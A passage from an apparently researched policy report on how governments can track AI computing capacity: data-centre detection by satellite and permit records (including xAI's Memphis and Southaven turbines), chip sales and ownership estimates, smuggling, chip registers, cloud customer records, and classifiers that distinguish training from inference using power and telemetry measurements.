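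These estimates also describe a site's capacity rather than the power it actually uses. Epoch AI expects a site to draw 60 to 80 per cent of its capacity on average, because of maintenance and idle time. A home government with access to a working electricity meter should prefer the meter's readings to estimates based on counting cooling fans in satellite images. The images are more useful to that government for checking on construction, assessing sites with their own generators, and testing what a company has reported.

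Some of the evidence also comes from the company itself. Epoch AI's early figure of 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips at xAI's Colossus 2 relied partly on posts by Elon Musk, xAI's founder, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The turbines and batteries looked ready in satellite images, but the chip count did not come from those images.

### Missing sites and unknown users

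When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 per cent of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. It now covers 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power, which has raised its share to 46 per cent. Much of the capacity missing at launch was evidently at sites that researchers could find once they looked. Given Epoch AI's margin of error, the database could still be missing anywhere from about a fifth to more than two-thirds of the world's capacity. Its coverage of the United States is probably better than the global figure, because most of the sites are there.

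Epoch AI prioritises large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Its cooling model also does not work for Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processor.

Officials may have trouble establishing whether even a known data centre does AI work. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a statistical model trained on sites with public evidence of AI chips or AI work, then used to find other sites with similar characteristics. Because companies disclose so little, the researchers treated sites without such evidence as unknown, and they used the results as a screen rather than a firm classification. An official could use a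 similar screen to decide which permit files to read first.

The user of a site is even harder to identify. Epoch AI names Google as the owner of the chips in Omaha but marks its entry for the user, Google DeepMind, as speculative, even though both belong to the same group. Identification is harder when an AI company rents from a cloud provider, because researchers may be unable to tell whether it has all of a building or a tenth of it. Sharper images will not settle that, so officials need the contract or the provider's records.

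### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, started its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in June 2024 and ran it partly on gas turbines. When residents asked about an air permit that month, the Shelby County Health Department had no record of one, although 18 turbines were already running, according to a letter from the civil rights organisation NAACP (2025). The Southern Environmental Law Center (2024), a legal group that opposed the turbines, also requested documents and received nothing relevant. One report on the type of turbine apparently relied on a social media user's reading of satellite images.

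The file was empty because the county considered the turbines temporary and exempt. Fortune (2025) reported that officials said the turbines could run for up to 364 days without a permit, but a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center said no such exemption existed for turbines. xAI said it was complying with the law.

In the winter of 2024–25 xAI applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. Aerial photographs taken on 31 March 2025 showed 35 on the site. Memphis's mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images in April showed more than 30 in operation, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. An official who relied on the application would have missed more than half the turbines.

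The Memphis Flyer reported that the health department replied that the temporary turbines were not relevant to the application for permanent ones. The department approved the 15 permanent turbines in July 2025. That month, Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reported that imaging still showed 24 turbines on the site. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in a satellite image from October.

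The Federation describes the 35 turbines as a clear violation of a permit offered in 2024. E&E News' *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* dates xAI's first application to the following winter and reports that none of the turbines had a permit until July 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the Federation's account. The photographs exposed a gap in the county's records. The legal dispute was over whether the turbines needed a permit.

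The same dispute arose in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI put turbines on trailers to power Colossus 2. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator accepted them as mobile and temporary, provided that each stayed for less than a year (Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025)). Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that journalists flew a thermal camera over the site in late January 2026 and found 15 of 27 turbines running without permits. The federal Environmental Protection Agency had restated earlier that month that such turbines need permits. The state replied that the federal rule had not changed the turbines' exemption under Mississippi law.

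In this case the regulator did have the numbers, from lists of turbines that xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech had been sending it rather than from a permit. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) includes a complete inventory. By July 2026 there were 69 temporary turbines. According to the inventory, exactly 27 of them had arrived by 6 January, which matches the journalists' count. An official who searched only the state's permits would have found 41 permanent turbines, approved in March 2026 under the subsidiary's name, but none of the turbines then supplying the power.

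The order set retirement dates for the temporary turbines and stated that running them without permits had not broken the state's rules. But on 30 October 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over the site. She wrote that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling lets the case proceed without deciding whether xAI broke the law. If other courts follow her reasoning, more trailer-mounted power plants will need permits and will therefore appear in permit files.

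An official could not work out the size of the data centre even from a complete inventory of its turbines. The 69 turbines could be expected to produce about 1.7 GW together under the local conditions assumed in the order, but Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has 946 MW of IT power, or roughly 1.1 to 1.3 GW in total. Some of the turbines were presumably spare or idle, and a comparison of emissions with capacity also suggests this. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) used hourly measurements from a NASA satellite instrument and found that pollution from the plant rose more slowly than the number of turbines.

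The satellite first detected a plume in December 2025. After February 2026, emissions of nitrogen oxides averaged 870 kilograms an hour, about 19 times the 47 kilograms expected from the 41 permanent turbines in the March permit. The two figures are for different machines, and most of the temporary turbines lacked the pollution controls that the permit requires. The method's main weakness for finding hidden power plants is that Gauld and colleagues could not have detected emissions at the permitted level, so a cleaner plant could supply the same data centre without the satellite detecting its plume.

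### How small a site can be and still be found

Colossus 2 is one of the largest data centres in the world. The best public evidence on whether satellite images can reveal much smaller ones comes from tests of a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres from above. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier found every site above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

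Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold. No test site was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results cannot show where in that range detection begins to fail. The usefulness of a nationwide search also depends on how often the classifier mistakes an ordinary building for a data centre. If it did so for one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false alarms, far more than the number of large AI sites.

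Koopmanschap and Barten explain why a limit near 10 MW is plausible. They compare sites of three sizes, assuming roughly 1 MW for every 1,000 H100-equivalents.

| Size of site | Appearance from above | Appearance in electricity records |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | A heavy, steady load, like that of a smelter or cryptocurrency mine |
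| 1,000 H100-equivalents, about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Similar to a large hotel or a cold-storage warehouse |
| 100 H100-equivalents, about 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Similar to a very large number of commercial customers |

The largest of the three could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is a strong clue that it houses a data centre. This clue is absent below 5 to 10 MW, where cooling towers are uneconomical. At the smallest size, the cooling equipment resembles the packaged air-conditioning units on 43 per cent of commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but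 only of the outside.

Electricity records become less useful at about the same rate. Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023) estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had more than 10 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a federal count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines. The 2023 figures are now too low, but one country still has few enough 10 MW customers for officials to look into each of them. For data centres above 0.1 MW, the estimate was 10,000 to 30,000, and these are mixed in with millions of shops, offices and cold stores. A government would need data centres to identify themselves, as those with at least 1 MW of IT power would be asked to do in the proposed federal survey.

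An official can learn more from satellite images and electricity records together than from either alone, since a building that looks ordinary may use a surprising amount of power. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They also acknowledge that there is little research on concealment, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

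A further problem is that the 10 MW limit depends on heat and cooling equipment, while the amount of computing that fits within it keeps growing. 10 MW of IT power would support about 14,000 H100-equivalents with the chips that Epoch AI assumes for Omaha's third building, and about 51,000 with those it projects for the fifth building in 2028. On the earlier assumptions of 40 per cent utilisation and a 90-day run, 51,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A site at the edge of what analysts can detect in images could therefore exceed the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest training runs probably passed in 2025.

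A company could also divide a training run among several smaller sites. This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips from the factory rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. The paper is mainly about agreements between states, but the argument also applies to a government monitoring companies in its own country. A 5 MW data centre may look like any other building, but its owner still has to obtain thousands of specialised chips.

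## Chip sales and ownership records

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of those chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but leave the manufacturing to TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory and the most expensive part of an AI chip. The main exception to this supply chain is the Chinese company Huawei, which relies on a separate one because American export controls restrict its access to TSMC. Huawei's products made up roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025.

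An official could count almost every new AI chip using the records of about ten companies. Most of the chip designers are American, so the US government can demand their records under US law, but TSMC's factories are mostly in Taiwan.

Memory shipments provide a check on the chip designers' figures. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and the H200, a later version with about the same speed, has 141. If memory makers delivered 100 million gigabytes to Nvidia, it could have built at most 1.25 million H100s or about 709,000 H200s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database that tracks how much memory, advanced silicon and packaging capacity the leading designers use.

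### From the factory to the data centre

A chip usually passes through several companies before anyone switches it on, and each step creates a different record.

| Step | Records | What they can show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC makes and packages the chip | Production orders, delivery notes | How many chips of each design exist | Who will own them |
| The designer sells it to a server maker | Invoices, revenue in securities filings | Sales in each quarter | Often the final customer |
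| The server enters the country | Customs entry | Date, value and importer | The final customer, if a distributor imports it |
| The server maker sells it to the owner | Invoices, the owner's accounts, loan documents | Buyer and price | Who will use it |
| The owner installs it | Equipment inventories, sometimes securities filings | Number of chips in service | What they compute |

Outsiders see few of these records. Orders and invoices stay with the companies, and many private firms publish no accounts. Loan documents can be more informative than accounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that borrowers sometimes pledge a whole data centre or cluster of chips as collateral. A lender that may have to seize the chips has its own reason to keep a list of them. American lenders usually file a public notice of their claim with a state government, though the notice may describe the collateral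 only in general terms.

Sales figures include chips that are not yet running. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and assembly and installation can take months more. Assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to service, Epoch AI estimates that designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only 16 million were operating. On that estimate, treating every chip sold as a working chip would have overstated the number in operation by a quarter. Accounts can also understate shipments of a new product. Epoch AI found that Nvidia had recently begun to ship its Rubin generation but had not reported any Rubin revenue by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

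### Chip counts from company revenue

Nvidia does not regularly publish how many AI chips it sells, so Epoch AI works the number out from its accounts:

chips sold = revenue from AI hardware × share earned by that type of chip ÷ average price

Nvidia reports the revenue every quarter. The share comes mostly from its executives' remarks to investors, and the price from press reports and analysts, who in early 2024 generally put an H100 at $25,000 to $40,000.

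Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given outsiders one good chance to check estimates of chip sales based on revenue. He said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. But Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. Its model estimated 4.3 million, slightly above Huang's figure. For Blackwell, the next generation, the model estimated 2.54 million chips, about 15 per cent below Huang's figure of 3 million.

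Together the two estimates come to 6.84 million chips, only 2 per cent below Huang's total, which suggests that Epoch AI may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. The model underestimates computing capacity by more, about 7 per cent, because a Blackwell chip has roughly the capacity of 2.5 H100s. Officials could also misread the company's own statements. Huang spoke of 6 million Blackwell processors, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each chip separately, so an official who took his figure as the number of chips would have doubled the true count.

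Most estimates are less certain than this comparison implies. The 90 per cent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly span a factor of two, or a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central figure. Epoch AI trusts its Nvidia figures most and its Amazon figures least, because Amazon discloses little and few analysts cover its chips.

Counts in H100-equivalents also miss part of a chip's usefulness for running a finished model, which depends on its memory and its links to other chips as well as its speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A government that tracked only H100-equivalents would underestimate how quickly companies are gaining the capacity to run such models.

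### Who owns the chips

The earlier count, in which researchers traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner, appears to be in H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten call the units chips, but the numbers match Epoch AI's estimates of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total, or 14.3 million. Adding about 0.85 million at CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, and 0.55 million at xAI gives 15.7 million. The number of physical chips also happened to be about 20 million.

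The computing capacity that chip designers sell each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024. At that pace, the world would have had roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026.

Dividing the total among companies takes more judgement than estimating it. Nvidia tells investors that its five largest cloud customers account for a little over half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each spends. Epoch AI estimates each company's share from analysts' figures and checks it against the company's reported capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment. For 2024 the analysts' figures implied that Meta accounted for about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Keeping that share for 2025 would have implied that Nvidia chips made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was expanding its AI work, so Epoch AI raised the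 share to about 13 per cent. The check works less well for Amazon, whose capital spending also pays for warehouses.

Press reports can be a poor substitute for such checks. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for Stargate Abilene. Epoch AI estimates that this many chips should have cost about $20 billion, including servers and networking, so the reported sum may cover other equipment or a later expansion.

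CoreWeave's limited disclosures make its chip holdings much easier to estimate. The company told investors it had 53,000 chips and 70 MW of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 MW a year later. The additional 197,000 chips came with 290 MW, or 1.47 kW each, very close to the 1.45 kW per H100 calculated earlier from server specifications. For 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, so Epoch AI assumed that the company bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. This gave an estimate of 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 811,000 to 866,000. As a test, Epoch AI calculated that CoreWeave should have earned $4.93 billion by renting out the chips in service. The company's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

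The interval would be too narrow if CoreWeave's purchases differed from everyone else's. Even so, a few figures in a securities filing have cut the error from about 50 per cent in either direction to a few per cent. A government that required every large owner to report its chips by type would get better numbers than analysts can.

That leaves 4.5 million H100-equivalents outside the named companies at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them known smaller companies and some unknown. Many of these owners are probably smaller cloud companies, of which there are dozens, and some are projects that foreign governments support. Most may not be hiding anything, but together they held about twice as much compute as OpenAI was using at the time.

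### Gaps in the domestic records

Companies need a licence from the American government to export advanced AI chips to a restricted country. An American company can buy 100,000 of the same chips for a site in Ohio without making a comparable filing, and the federal government keeps no register of where they go.

Customs entries fill part of this gap, since the United States imports most of its AI chips. Federal Reserve staff (2026) have charted monthly AI-related imports, and Epoch AI has used customs and production data to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. These are national totals and do not show what any one company bought. Individual entries name the importer, but that may be a server maker or distributor supplying many customers. If TSMC's new Arizona factories and American assemblers come to make complete servers, those servers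 will not pass through customs.

Chip sales records are also a weak source on companies that design their own chips. According to Epoch AI, Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Google has bought these through Broadcom, an American chip company that places the orders with TSMC, so researchers must estimate the number from Broadcom's revenue and the cost of making a TPU. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Josh You, 2026) estimates that about 800,000 chips were delivered in the third quarter of 2026. That quarter's output exceeds Epoch AI's central estimate of the compute any one AI developer was using at the end of 2025. Officials also can no longer assume that Google owns every TPU, since Anthropic planned to buy a large number in 2026.

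Leasing causes the largest gap in these records for an official interested in a particular AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers had available in December 2025, regardless of who owned it.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 per cent interval | Main owners of the chips |
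|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI and outside investors |

The estimate for SpaceXAI is by far the most precise, because the company mostly used its own chips in a few well-studied buildings. For Google DeepMind, the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom. Its parent company, Google, owns the chips but does not say how it divides them among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. An official who searched ownership records for OpenAI would find almost nothing, although the company probably had more compute than any other developer.

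Legal ownership can be misleading even when a company runs its own site. xAI shares ownership of Colossus 2 with outside investors, and Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will have a similar arrangement. The invoice or loan may then be in the name of a joint venture that officials don't recognise.

Resold chips are even harder to track. The seller's accounts may record that it disposed of equipment without giving the number of chips or the buyer's name, and a private buyer may publish nothing. Resold chips can still be useful. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found that the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. The first H100s reached customers in late 2022, so companies may soon sell many of them while they are still good enough to train strong models. Epoch AI's totals also do not subtract retired chips, though retirements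 have had little effect so far because most chips are new.

### Smuggling as a test of tracking

Smuggling provides the best evidence of how well sellers and officials know where chips are. The United States has broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so both groups have had years to build a tracking system.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It notes that this is somewhat higher than the estimates of the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, though each central figure lies within the others' ranges. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 alone.

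The top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom, a much wider spread than for chip sales. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, but it is larger than the 615,000 H100-equivalents SpaceXAI was using in December 2025. A tracking system could therefore account correctly for 97 per cent of chips and still miss enough to supply a leading AI developer.

Chips tend to go missing after the designer's first sale. In 2026 American prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of shipping Nvidia servers worth at least $500 million, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion, to China. Separately, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. Detecting that shortfall requires comparing the orders in Nvidia's sales records with the chips actually installed.

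Investigators can also compare two parties' records of the same trade. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Investigators can use the difference to decide where to look, though it does not prove smuggling, since customs offices can classify the same goods differently. A home government could similarly compare what server makers say they delivered with what data-centre owners say they received.

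Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Both statements can be true because a chip designer can follow the rules on its own sales without knowing where a server maker's customers take the machines.

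Officials would probably lose track of a smaller share of chips at home. American companies can buy AI chips legally and have had little reason to disguise their purchases, whereas smugglers deliberately hide theirs. Companies could start hiding purchases too if the government began to treat a large stock of chips as grounds for an investigation.

### Location checks and chip registers

Proposals in Washington have focused on the export problem. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, directed the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips have a way of verifying their location before companies export them. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server.

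This kind of location check can show whether a chip is in Texas or Shanghai, but not which building it is in. The bill as introduced would also do little about chips that American companies buy for use in the United States, which are the ones that matter for judging a domestic AI company. But if Nvidia built the feature into every chip, officials could use it to confirm that an owner had not moved its chips far from their declared site.

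Registers that cover every chip appear mostly in plans for international agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for such agreements and found that seven include a register of chip locations and six would track chips from production. Because a register tracks each chip separately, it also covers chips at sites too small to find by satellite. However, Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a violator who needs fewer chips can more easily divert enough of them in transit.

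*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the strictest of these plans. It would ban any group of chips faster than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would need about two and a half years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount above which the agreement would prohibit a training run. The plan is meant to halt the development of superhuman AI worldwide. A government that only wanted to know which of its companies could train a leading model could set the limit at thousands of chips. The closest American precedent is the 2023 executive order's reporting rule for large clusters.

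A complete domestic register would list the type, owner and address of every AI chip. Officials could then count a company's chips instead of relying on estimates that may be wrong by half, and the count would set a firm maximum on the company's computation. A company with 5,000 H100s could perform at most about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, even at full rated speed, so officials could rule out a 10²⁶ FLOP run in that time. With a million H100s, the maximum is about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 150 times the size of that run, so officials could rule out very little for the biggest companies.

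The maximum would also apply to the wrong company unless the register included leases. By ownership alone, Anthropic would have had almost no compute at the end of 2025. The count would also include chips that nobody is using. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. The register would have the same kind of entry for a chip in a warehouse as for one training an unannounced model.

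## Cloud customer records and measurements of what chips are doing

A company that rents out chips has to know which of them are in use and whom to bill, so its records can show who is using the hardware and whether it is running, which a register of chips does not. These records matter most for companies that rent nearly all their hardware, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What a provider knows about a customer

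Cloud providers collect a good deal of information without reading a customer's code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) and *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describe this information.

| Record | Why the provider has it | What it can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Billing and account security | Which company is renting | Whether it is acting for someone else |
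| Number and type of chips, rental period | The provider has to reserve the machines | The most computation the customer could have done | How much it did |
| Network traffic, electricity use | Equipment monitoring | Whether the machines work as one group | What they are computing |
| How busy each chip's processor and memory are | Fault-finding, though only some providers collect it | How much of the rented capacity the customer used | Which model it was for |

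Cloud providers do not normally look at a customer's code, training data or settings, so they cannot tell what data a model was trained on or whether its developer has tested it for dangerous abilities.

The difference between the second and fourth rows can determine whether a customer has crossed a legal threshold. Suppose a company rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days. At full rated speed, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold. The invoice would be the same in both cases, so a regulator would need a measure of utilisation.

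Identifying a customer of that size should be easy. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the rental would cost about $58 million, and no provider would extend that much credit to a customer it didn't know. Small customers are harder to identify. Companies told the US Commerce Department that providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, although they normally ask for an email address and a payment method.

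### Providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues propose that governments use cloud providers much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Providers would keep records of large customers, check what those customers say about their computing, and cut off those that break the rules. Providers would also protect customers' models from theft.

In the simplest version, an AI developer tells its provider what a large job is for, for example training several small models rather than one big one. The provider compares this statement with its own measurements and reports any serious mismatch to the regulator. The provider could give the government general figures on compute use on request, but would keep detailed records to itself unless an investigation or court case required them. Small customers would be exempt.

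Cloud providers' records are useful to a government because they give it a second source besides the AI company itself. A company that wanted to understate its training would have to mislead its provider as well as the regulator. But the provider earns a great deal from its largest AI customers and is often their close partner, so it has a commercial reason to accept a doubtful explanation.

Heim and colleagues judged record keeping highly feasible with existing tools. They thought providers could probably also recognise large pre-training and inference jobs, but could not confirm finer details, such as the type of training data, without seeing the customer's code or data. A technique called confidential computing might eventually let customers prove such details without revealing the rest of their code or data.

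### The customer-identification rule proposed in 2024

The United States took a step towards this arrangement in January 2024, but only for foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American providers of rented computing verify the identity of every foreign customer and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* adds that providers would have had to meet minimum standards for these checks and certify their compliance every year. According to a summary on Mondaq, they would have had one year from the final rule to set up the checks.

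The proposal would also have required providers to report any deal they knew of that could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with the potential to assist malicious hacking. Providers would have had to name the customer and disclose the training run. The Commerce Department was to define such models by technical conditions and update the definition as the technology changed.

The proposal's identity checks came mainly from an executive order issued in January 2021, and its training reports from the 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. No final version appears to have been issued by late 2026.

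The Commerce Department took a different approach to cloud computing in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule, effective 19 November, to stop companies from getting around chip export controls by renting the chips remotely. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

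The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s at one data centre or across several linked ones. To stay below it, a provider has to find out where a customer's ultimate parent company is based and how much compute the customer gets across all linked sites. A government would want the same facts about its own AI companies, but neither the 2024 proposal nor the 2026 rule was written to collect them about an American company renting from an American provider. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the records to domestic customers whose compute use reaches the frontier level.

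### Why training looks different from inference

Customer records can show how many chips a company used, but not whether it used them to train a model. Finding that out requires workload classification, which uses outside measurements to tell whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else.

Classification is possible because thousands of chips work in step during a large training run. Each group of chips processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change. The groups then exchange results, apply the same update and begin again. Chips draw a lot of power while calculating and less while they wait for the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* relies on published measurements in which the cycle lasts about a second, calculation fills 55 to 80 per cent of it, and power falls by roughly 30 per cent during the exchange.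 A cluster that draws 100 MW at its peak would drop to about 70 MW and recover about once a second.

The exchange also produces heavy network traffic. Seferis and Fist explain that copies of a model training in parallel typically send each other data comparable in size to the model after every step. For a model with a trillion internal numbers, stored in two bytes each, that is 2 terabytes per step. Training clusters therefore need special high-speed links.

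Inference has no such shared rhythm. Each copy of the model runs on its own group of chips and has little reason to communicate with the other copies. Requests arrive at different times, and the software continually adds new ones and drops finished ones, so many of the resulting fluctuations cancel out. The combined swing of 10,000 chips is about 100 times that of a single chip if they vary independently, but 10,000 times if they vary in step.

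Training and running a model also differ in what a single chip does. Running a model takes one pass through it. Training adds a second pass in the opposite direction, which needs about twice as much computation as the first, and then a short operation that updates the model's numbers.

### Experiments on individual chips and servers

The broadest test so far used readings that a provider can already collect. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine built-in measurements from Nvidia chips every second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of chip, from a laptop model to the B200, a data-centre chip two generations newer than the A100. The jobs included training, inference, cryptocurrency mining, scientific simulation and video rendering. A classifier built from some of the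 jobs distinguished training from other work in the rest with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

That figure is less impressive when training is rare. The classifier missed about 1 per cent of training and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work. If 10 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs were training runs, those rates would produce about 10 correct flags and 30 false ones. A provider could accept the false flags if it investigated every flag before reporting anyone.

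Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training as other work, in several rounds. Their improved classifier caught between 43 and 87 per cent of the hardest cases, which they had designed knowing how an earlier version worked. Training spread over several chips was much easier to recognise, at 99.6 per cent or better, partly because of the traffic between chips. This is encouraging for large runs, though their largest machine had only eight chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests also taking measurements from network switches, which in a cloud data centre belong to the provider.

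A company that owns its chips can alter their built-in readings by changing the software that reports them. A cloud customer cannot easily do this, because the provider controls the machine. To avoid relying on that software, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was the brief step that updates the model's weights.

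Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training, each of which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier identified at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth, which used a rewriting operation. Adding a rule aimed at that operation raised the figure to at least 98 per cent.

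A classifier that learns from examples of disguised training may fail against a new disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this problem by recording only the operator's declared work (inference and idling) and flagging anything that looked different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training. In continuous monitoring, it found all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds.

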